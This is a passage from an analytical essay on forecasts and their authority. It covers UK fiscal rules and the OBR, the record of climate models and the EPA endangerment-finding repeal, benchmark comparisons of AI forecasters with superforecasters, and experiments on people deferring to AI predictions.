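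By the same calculation, the £14 billion of measures, which included cuts to disabled people's benefits, raised the chance of meeting the rule by about six percentage points. The chance would have been 48% with a forecast deficit of about £4 billion, and it was 54% with headroom of £9.9 billion. The package looked far more decisive because the rule turns a small change in probability into the difference between failing and passing.

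To raise the chance of meeting the targets to 80%, a chancellor would need headroom of about £80 billion, three times the amount Reeves raised in taxes in November 2025. How much a country should pay for a better chance of meeting its targets is a question of values that forecasts can't settle, like the city's threshold for putting up its flood barriers.

In *headroom on the headroom*, the blogger Dan Davies (2026) thinks that basing a rule on such a figure does damage. Forecast errors are random, so every six months the OBR's report reveals either a "war chest" or a "black hole", and governments change their plans in response. Day-to-day spending is hard to cut quickly, so investment suffers most, although it benefits most from long-term planning. Davies also argues that fiscal policy has had much worse results since 2010. This is weaker evidence against the OBR, because the same period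 included a pandemic and two energy shocks.

### Who is constraining whom?

Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, complained that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) was "effectively dictating to elected politicians". The economist Simon Wren-Lewis quotes him in Mainly Macro's *Fiscal watchdogs, pluralist democracy, technocracy and evidence based policy* (2026) and replies that the OBR has no such power. A government may publish a more optimistic forecast of its own and explain why it disagrees, or ignore the OBR altogether. Liz Truss's government ignored it in September 2022, when it announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and the government soon abandoned most of the cuts.

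Wren-Lewis accepts that this makes it politically very difficult to defy the OBR, but he thinks the difficulty is deserved because the public and investors are right to trust the OBR more than they trust ministers. This is a good defence of trusting the forecast, but a weaker answer to the charge that the OBR has too much power, because it describes how a body with no right to give orders comes to be obeyed. Investors' fears are also partly self-fulfilling. If investors treat the OBR's approval as a sign of safety, a government that goes without it will pay more to borrow, which worsens its finances even if its own forecast was reasonable.

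*The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a submission to the inquiry from the Resolution Foundation think tank, compares the OBR to a football referee, whose decision may settle a close match, but says the remedy is to play better. It cites research suggesting that fiscal rules monitored by an independent body reduce a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average, which would save Britain £37 billion to £55 billion a year. Those figures apply an international average to Britain's whole debt and don't measure what the OBR has saved. Countries that adopt such rules may differ from others in ways that would reassure investors anyway. The estimate also covers the rules and the monitoring together, so it doesn't show how much the forecaster contributes.

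Defenders of the OBR have a stronger argument when they point out that ministers write the rules. In *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests*, an article for the Institute for Government, Tetlow calls the rules "self-defined". She argues that chancellors have faced unpleasant choices because the economy has grown so slowly, and that hiding the problem would only make it worse. Henry Hill of ConservativeHome, quoted in The Week, says the OBR has no more power than bathroom scales. He adds that governments themselves distort the forecasts. The OBR has to take stated policy at face value, so when ministers keep promising to raise fuel duty next year and then don't, the forecast includes revenue that never arrives.

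If the fiscal rule had allowed a small deficit in March 2025, Reeves would not have needed to find £14 billion that month, even with the same forecast. The defenders are therefore right that much of the power lies in the rule. But under the actual rule, a Treasury forecast that she could influence might also have spared her the cuts. The constraint comes from combining a strict rule with a forecaster whom ministers can't overrule. Chancellors have repeatedly changed the rules, but each change risks alarming investors, and Healey inherited rules that Reeves had chosen.

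In *The OBR is throttling Britain's economy* (2026), Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former transport secretary, supports keeping the OBR but objects to the five-year forecast. If a training programme costs £1 billion a year and begins to save £2 billion a year in its seventh year, closing it improves the budget in year five by £1 billion, while the losses come after the forecast has ended. Haigh gives the example of Sure Start, a programme for young children and their families, which the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) found had more than paid for itself in the long run.

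She overstates her case in saying that the system recognizes only spending cuts, since Reeves's tax rises in November 2025 also increased headroom. But the system is biased against slow returns, much like the bias that rewarded Volt in the Netherlands. A longer forecast would reduce this bias but would have larger errors. The OBR's David Miles and Tom Josephs warned that a ten-year horizon would make their report "less credible", according to City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change*. The Treasury Committee's compromise would give MPs better information about long-term benefits, but headroom would remain a five-year figure, so chancellors would have the same incentive to cut.

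Merlo and Leung (2025), in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, think it makes sense to delegate forecasting, because economists who disagree about productivity mostly share the same goals, whereas politicians disagree about the goals themselves. An independent forecast can even strengthen democracy by letting Parliament and the public check the government's figures. But they blame ministers when they consider only policies whose effects the OBR can estimate, which turns "evidence-based" policy into "evidence-bounded" policy. The Treasury then adjusts small incentives with well-known effects and neglects larger reforms. Witnesses from the IFS raised a similar concern with a House of Lords committee, according to Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025). One of them, Helen Miller, said that officials spend too much time gaming the OBR's estimates.

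Technical disagreements are hard to separate from political ones once a rule depends on the forecast. In November 2025, economists could reasonably have defended either the old or the new estimate of productivity growth, and the choice between them was worth £16 billion. Merlo and Leung advise ministers to stop hiding behind the OBR and explain publicly when and why they disagree with it. That would be healthier, but a chancellor who remembers 2022 may be afraid to disagree in public.

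Some reformers would go further and give the OBR power to decide. Before she took office, Reeves proposed that the OBR alone should declare when a crisis justified suspending the fiscal rules, and others have suggested that an expert committee should set the level of government borrowing. An IFS article rejects both ideas because experts don't agree on what counts as an economic crisis, and the amount a country borrows determines how much debt it leaves to the next generation. If Britain discovered a huge new oilfield, it could spend the money, cut taxes, repay debt or save for its grandchildren, and economists have no special qualification to choose among these.

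Accuracy alone doesn't explain why either body became so influential. The CPB gained most of its influence over elections after Nelson and Lucas had exposed the weaknesses of large economic models. Tetlow points out that the OBR was too optimistic about productivity for years, and she thinks this made it easier for Reeves's predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, to cut taxes before the 2024 election. Investors trusted the OBR anyway, largely because it published its assumptions and didn't face election. Even if the Treasury hired better forecasters and reduced the average error, investors would still wonder whether the chancellor had chosen the numbers.

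## What authority have climate models earned?

Climate models have a better long-range record than the economic models behind British and Dutch budgets, but people dispute the climate models' authority far more fiercely. A climate model uses physics to calculate how the air, oceans and ice respond when greenhouse gases trap more heat. Scientists usually call the results projections because each depends on an assumption about future emissions.

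### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of average global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming observed afterward, through 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A climate projection can be wrong because the modellers got the physics wrong, or because they misjudged how much greenhouse gas people would emit. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that some modellers assumed carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020. The actual figure was about 414, so their temperature projections would have been wrong even if they had got the physics exactly right.

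To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, which is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, from greenhouse gases and other human influences. They then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing.

Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade while forcing grew by 0.6 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by 0.2°C per decade while forcing grew by 0.4. The temperature projection was 50% too high, but both cases imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of CO2, so the model was right about how temperature responds to forcing. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

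The NASA scientist James Hansen presented a famous climate projection to the US Senate in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by 54%, but the forcing it assumed grew 27% faster than the real forcing did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so Hansen's model warmed about a fifth too much for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

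The adjusted test measures how well the models estimate the warming that each level of emissions would cause, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to cut. Critics might suspect that the adjustment lets modellers explain away any miss, but that would be true only if modellers claimed to predict emissions.

The results are good but not spectacular. The study gives each projection a skill score, which is roughly 1 minus its error as a share of the observed warming, so a perfect projection scores 1 and a prediction of no change scores 0. The average score was 0.69, which means the typical error was about 30%. Adjusting for forcing raised the number of consistent projections from 10 to 14 but left the average score at 0.69. Part of that rise may therefore reflect uncertainty about past forcing, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

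A forecast of no change is an easy baseline to beat. By the 1990s, extending the recent trend would have been a harder one. In the early 1970s, extending the trend would have done badly because scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so the early projections are more impressive. Several of them did benefit from luck, because two omissions had opposite effects. Ignoring the time oceans take to warm exaggerated the projected warming, while leaving out gases other than carbon dioxide reduced it.

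These are also not 17 independent tests, since they all concern the same planet over overlapping years. Hubbert's curve also had only one history to match. But climate scientists can test their physics in other ways. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, Hansen's group predicted that the volcano's haze would cool the world by about half a degree, and it did.

### Models that run hot

Newer models aren't always better. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C. Nearly a fifth of the latest models projected more than 5°C. Many of these "hot" models had also simulated too much warming over recent decades, so the IPCC used observations and other evidence to correct its main projections. Researchers who just average the models can still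 overestimate warming. If four models project 3°C and a fifth, doubtful model projects 5.5°C, the fifth raises the average by half a degree, to 3.5°C.

The hot models show that a forecaster's good record doesn't guarantee that its successors will be accurate. Hausfather and colleagues describe the projections they tested as obsolete for practical use. The success of those projections supports the basic physics that modern models share, but each new model still has to match the observations.

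More recent tests have had mixed results. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist of Tulane University and colleagues checked the IPCC's 1996 projection that the sea would rise almost 8 centimetres over 30 years. It rose about 9 centimetres, although the panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres. Single years are harder to predict. The year 2023 was about 0.2°C hotter than scientists expected, and Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, wrote in 2024 that known causes couldn't account for the gap.

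### Beyond the global average

This record is strongest for the planet's average temperature, but the city is more interested in how much rain will fall on the hills above its river in 2070. A model that makes one half of a region 10% too wet and the other half 10% too dry can still get the region's total rainfall right, even though its forecast is wrong for everyone who lives there.

Local weather depends heavily on winds and storm tracks, which models simulate less reliably than overall warming. In 2023 Robert Vautard and colleagues found that extreme summer heat in western Europe had increased faster than in almost all model simulations, partly because of changes in winds. The council can be confident that warmer air holds more water, about 7% more per degree, and that the heaviest downpours will tend to get heavier, but it should plan for a wide range of floods on its own river.

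Climate models had great influence before anyone could check their predictions against several decades of observations. Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne, who studied the relationship between climate science and policy in the 1990s, argued that researchers and officials had reinforced each other's faith in large global models. Officials wanted predictions to base policy on, which justified spending on the models. The models, in turn, made it seem natural to treat climate as a single global problem that prediction could help manage. In a 1996 paper, they added that advisers often described uncertainty in ways that protected their own authority, for example as something more research would reduce.

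This was a reasonable warning in 1996. The record since then has justified much of the trust in the temperature projections, but people also trust the models on questions where they have no record. The geographer Mike Hulme (2011) called this "epistemological slippage" in an essay on reducing the future to climate. Researchers who can predict temperature but not politics, technology or migration may use temperature as a proxy for all of them. For instance, a study might calculate how a hotter climate would affect today's farms and present the result as a forecast of hunger in 2080, which assumes that farmers will still be planting the same crops.

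A United Nations University institute warned in 2005 that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. Refugees did not appear in those numbers, and there was no agreed way to count them. Whether people flee a drought depends on wages, wars and borders as well as rainfall. The forecast's failure is not evidence against the temperature projections, which didn't depend on it.

### Putting a price on warming

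Governments often use integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified climate with a simplified economy, to decide how far to cut emissions. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called these models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He objected that modellers chose important inputs almost arbitrarily, and that the equations linking warming to economic losses had no firm basis in theory or data.

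Two such equations show the difficulty. One comes from an older version of the economist William Nordhaus's DICE, the best-known model of this kind. Martin Weitzman proposed an alternative in which damage grows much faster at high temperatures.

| Warming | Loss of output, DICE | Loss of output, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since the nineteenth century. At that level the two equations give practically the same loss, so experience so far can't show which is right for 6°C of warming.

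Even if economists knew the damage, they would have to decide how much it matters today. They commonly use a discount rate, *r*, which shrinks the value of future losses each year:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Here *g* is the rate at which incomes grow, *η* reflects how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is how much less we count people's welfare only because they live later. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, and Nordhaus chose very different values for *η* and *δ*. The table applies both sets to $1,000 billion of damage 100 years from now, assuming incomes grow by 2% a year.

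| | *δ* | *η* | Discount rate | Value of the damage today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $5 billion |

Nordhaus defended his discounting values as matching the returns that people actually receive on investments. But using market returns to decide what we owe people who aren't yet born is a moral choice, and it has large consequences. In his 2018 Nobel lecture, Nordhaus presented an "optimal" policy that would let the world warm by about 3.5°C by 2100. Two years later, Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the model's climate science and damage estimates and used discounting values that experts had recommended in a survey. With most of those values, the optimal policy kept warming below 2°C.

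Pindyck criticizes treating the models' output as an answer, but his criticism isn't an argument against cutting emissions. He supports a carbon tax because he thinks the risk of a catastrophe justifies one even without a precise estimate of the damage.

### Who chooses the path?

The IPCC requires its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It assesses published research and can report how much warming would follow from each emissions path, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the threshold to others. Governments approve its summaries line by line, so the summaries are also a product of negotiation.

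The rule works well for the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding a given temperature. In 2021 the IPCC gave these budgets for 1.5°C, counting from the start of 2020:

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years at 40 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 12.5 |
| 67% | 400 | 10 |
| 83% | 300 | 7.5 |

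Scientists can estimate every row, but choosing one means deciding how much risk to accept. The choice of 1.5°C was also political. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, the goal that low-lying island states had demanded because warming threatened their land.

The line between informing policy and prescribing it is less clear when researchers choose which emissions paths to study. For years, many of them used RCP8.5, a scenario with an enormous expansion of coal, as "business as usual". Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that this label was misleading because such high emissions had become increasingly unlikely. A projection for that scenario might be correct about the warming those emissions would cause, but a council that took it for a forecast would prepare for more warming than was likely.

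Scenarios can also make a policy look available before anyone has shown that it is. In the IPCC's 2014 report, 101 of the 116 scenarios with a good chance of staying below 2°C relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Most of these assumed that people would grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon, which nobody had done at close to the necessary scale.

The discount rate helps determine whether the cheapest path in a climate model cuts emissions now or relies on removing carbon later. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 now and removing a tonne in 60 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, the future $200 is worth about $11 today, so waiting is cheaper. At 1%, it is worth about $110, so cutting emissions now is cheaper. If cuts are delayed and the removal technology then fails, the people alive in 60 years will have to live with the extra warming.

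Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of climate science, argued in 2017 and 2018 that these pathways had helped to make large-scale carbon removal a legitimate part of climate policy with little public debate about its risks. They thought the IPCC should acknowledge that its scenarios influence which futures governments take seriously. The panel can fairly reply that the scenarios only described ways to meet a target governments had set, and that years of delay had left few easy ones. But its 2018 report on 1.5°C included a path with much lower energy use that removed carbon only through forests and better land use. Physics therefore didn't require the heavy reliance on an untested technology, which came partly from the modellers' assumptions.

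### Rejecting a forecast to avoid a policy

People who think a climate projection dictates a policy have a motive to reject the projection if they dislike the policy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in 2014 by showing Americans a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed solution. Only 22% of Republicans accepted the projected warming when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Liberals showed a similar tendency in another experiment, playing down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

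Rejecting a climate forecast because one dislikes the policy attached to it is as serious a mistake as letting the forecast decide the policy. A voter may accept every temperature projection and still oppose a carbon tax, for example because of its effect on poor households. Politicians blur the difference between a scientific finding and a policy when they present the two together. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, its head, Lisa Jackson, promised a solution that would "create millions of green jobs", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* People who doubted the jobs could easily come to doubt the danger.

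That "endangerment finding" had legal force because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if the agency's head judges that it "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress thus required the agency to act on a forecast, but let it judge how much danger was enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2007, by five votes to four, that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. The EPA then based its finding on assessments by the IPCC and two American scientific bodies, and from 2010 it set limits on vehicle emissions.

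In 2025 the Trump administration moved to withdraw the finding. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers to write a report on climate science, shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The five researchers' report, published in July, played down the dangers of warming. The EPA's proposal to repeal the finding argued, among other things, that the science was too uncertain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this argument relied heavily on a draft of the report.

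Eighty-five climate scientists reviewed the report and called it "not scientifically credible", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist whose work the report cited, said it correctly described her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide. But it omitted her other results, which showed that doubling carbon dioxide cut the protein in wheat and rice by about 10% and the B vitamins by about 30%.

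The report's criticisms of hot models and extreme scenarios were better supported, and climate scientists had already made them. These criticisms justify discarding some projections, but they don't undermine a finding the EPA made before the hot models or RCP8.5 existed.

A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the Energy Department had run the group in violation of the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, public records and a fair balance of views, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The judge didn't decide whether the report was right. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated that law, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

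When the EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, it had already dropped the scientific argument, and it said in a footnote to the final rule that it did not rely on the report. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) mainly argues that Congress never authorized the agency to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. That argument is about who may decide, and someone can make it without disputing any forecast.

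The EPA also uses climate modelling to defend the rule. It argues that eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would change temperatures and sea levels by less than the margin of error in measuring them, so regulating those emissions is futile. It can consistently accept the models and oppose the regulation. But these vehicles produced about 4% of the world's emissions in 2005, and if 25 sources each produced 4%, each could make the same argument, although together they would cause all the damage. In 2009 the EPA argued the opposite, that "contributors must do their part" even if each share is small. Estimating the size of a share with a model doesn't settle whether the emitter has a duty to cut it.

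Economic estimates have not settled the argument. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA estimated in 2024 that its latest vehicle standards would bring net benefits, but in 2026 it estimated that repealing them would bring net benefits in three of four scenarios. The methods differed, and the 2026 analysis left out the health effects of other pollutants.

Massachusetts, two dozen other states and territories, health and environmental groups, and 18 young people are challenging the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the repeal or put the case on hold, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the case was still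 pending on 19 November, so the repeal remains in force for now. The Harvard programme warns that if the courts accept the EPA's reading of the Act, future administrations won't be able to use it to regulate greenhouse gases either. Better climate projections wouldn't restore that power, but Congress could restore it by changing the law.

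## How accurate are AI forecasters, and do people defer to them?

Unlike a climate model, which forecasts only the climate, an AI forecaster will give a probability for almost any event someone can describe, from an election in Nepal to next month's petrol price. The best of these systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. A city could therefore buy forecasts of floods, crime and house prices from the same company, and the councillor could make the same argument about all of them.

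### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a program that guides it through research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a leading system from the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It then collects recent material and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models each make a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

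The forecasting website Metaculus runs simpler bots for comparison. Each one searches the internet and then answers a prompt of about thirty lines. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about. It also includes an instruction to favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". The bot usually answers five times and combines the results.

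In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Its rationale was that researchers would have to defeat more than 200 viruses, regulators would have to approve the treatments in time, and people would have to keep using them against a mild illness. If each step had a 40% chance once the previous one had succeeded, for example, the chance of all three would be about 6%. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can score them until 2040.

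### Have they caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Its index is

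100 × (1 − √*B*),

where *B* is the average Brier score after an adjustment for how hard the questions were. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The economist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these scores:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
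| Language models with no special tuning | over 61 |

As Harford explains, someone could also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. The best forecasters are therefore much better than guesswork but still far from certainty.

In July 2026 the institute announced that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the institute cautions that the margins of error are wide and that the results suggest parity more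 than superiority.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to revise them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes much of the objection. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute as confirming that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions. The institute therefore has to estimate how the two sets compare in difficulty, and it says this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the largest doubt about the comparison.

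### Borrowed accuracy

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the crowd's forecasts. For each market question, ForecastBench gives its forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. People set this price by betting on the event, so it serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 is the maximum.

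*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts on market questions, compared 527 human and AI entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the few that would look good by luck. The two that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

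The institute's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading systems, did much better when they were given the market price. They scored 68.1 on market questions with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so most of their apparent skill came from the people who had placed the bets. A city that asked such a model about its own water meadow would not get that help, because nobody is betting on the meadow.

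Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying market prices can't fully explain either score. Still, the *Financial Times* found that an AI system matched but did not beat the market in forecasting American interest-rate decisions, and the system's explanations cited market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters' 100% forecast of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. That success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the market's probability was 93%, the superforecasters' Brier score for that question was better by only 0.005, and their score would have been the worst possible if the cut hadn't come.

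### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids most of these problems by giving people and bots the same questions at about the same time. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professionals with excellent records answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best of 173 bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot could qualify through luck on those 99. It then combined each team's forecasts into a single forecast per question.

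For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 72%, the bots score about −10.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio, which shows how much probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome for every 100 points from the professionals.

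| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' probability per 100 from professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91.5 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 83.8 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 81.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7 |

The professionals won three of the first four contests by margins that luck could not easily explain. They also won both contests in 2026, but by margins that could well be due to chance. The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In its individual rankings, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. All 274 together scored −12.08, probably because the weak bots' forecasts diluted the strong ones'.

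These contests are a better test than ForecastBench because the human forecasts are recent and the professionals could work together. Their main limitation is that the questions cover only a few months.

Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions each season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. In July, forecasters on the site gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, and has since changed his mind. But he compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, and luck can strongly affect the results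 of a contest with only fifty questions.

### The Millennium Prize miss

Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, according to Smithsonian Magazine. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky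 (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

One such miss proves little, but it fits a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. If these errors were only bad luck, some should have been overestimates. A likely reason is that forecasters favour the status quo, a habit Metaculus also writes into its prompt. This habit improves forecasts about most elections and treaties, but it misleads forecasters about a technology that is changing quickly.

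Skill at forecasting technical progress also often fails to carry over to politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records on AI's technical progress earned them largely by taking trend lines seriously, which often doesn't work for politics. For example, the technical predictions in the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly came true, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

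### Giving up a certain dollar

People may let an AI's predictions affect their choices before it has a track record on any subject. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Each participant could take both boxes or only Box B.

The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Their choice could not change what was in Box B, which held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only that box and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.

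| | Box B holds $3 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B holds. The argument for taking only Box B is that a good predictor will usually have predicted that choice, so people who make it will usually find $3. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, someone who reasons this way expects 3*a* dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *a*) dollars from both boxes, so taking only Box B looks better if *a* is above two-thirds.

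No AI actually predicted anything, and the researchers told participants nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy. In the first study, 41% of those who heard about an AI prediction took only Box B, giving up a certain dollar, compared with 26% of those who heard that a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, larger study, 45% took only Box B when they had just read about the AI system and 42% when they had chatted with it first, compared with 15.3% for a random process. Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

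About 43% of the participants in the AI groups gave up the dollar. If Box B had always been full, those participants would have received $3 instead of $4, which would have cut the groups' average earnings by 10.7%. If it had always been empty, they would have received nothing instead of $1, which would have cut the average by 42.9%.

Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That overstates the effect, because many people also left the dollar behind when a random process filled the box. The AI label raised the share who left it by 15 percentage points in the first study and about 28 in the second.

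Belief in the AI's accuracy also doesn't explain who gave up the dollar. Participants in the second study estimated that accuracy at about 62% on average, below the two-thirds at which taking only Box B begins to look worthwhile. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain it either.

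AI predictions also didn't influence people more than a human expert's did. In a third study, 303 participants read stories with the same structure, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelance task. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had.

In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. One group faced an "AI" that always predicted they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B got nothing and saw the prediction fail. The share who did so fell from round to round but was still 30.6% in the fifth, twice the share with a random process in the second study. However, the second study involved a single choice rather than repeated rounds, and some players in the last study may just have hoped that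 the next box would be full. Over the five rounds, the accuracy of the fixed predictions in the two groups together rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour, a small example of how a forecast can help make itself true. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought that the AI was learning.

The amounts were tiny, and nobody gave the participants an order or asked whether the AI had a right to influence them. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about authority than the term "predictive authority" suggests, but it shows that a forecaster can influence people's choices without any track record.

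### Does accuracy make a system seem legitimate?

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI systems they could understand, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between understanding and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same situations. Lazar argued that power over people most needs to be explained when a decision matters most, but the public seems most willing to give up the explanation in those cases.

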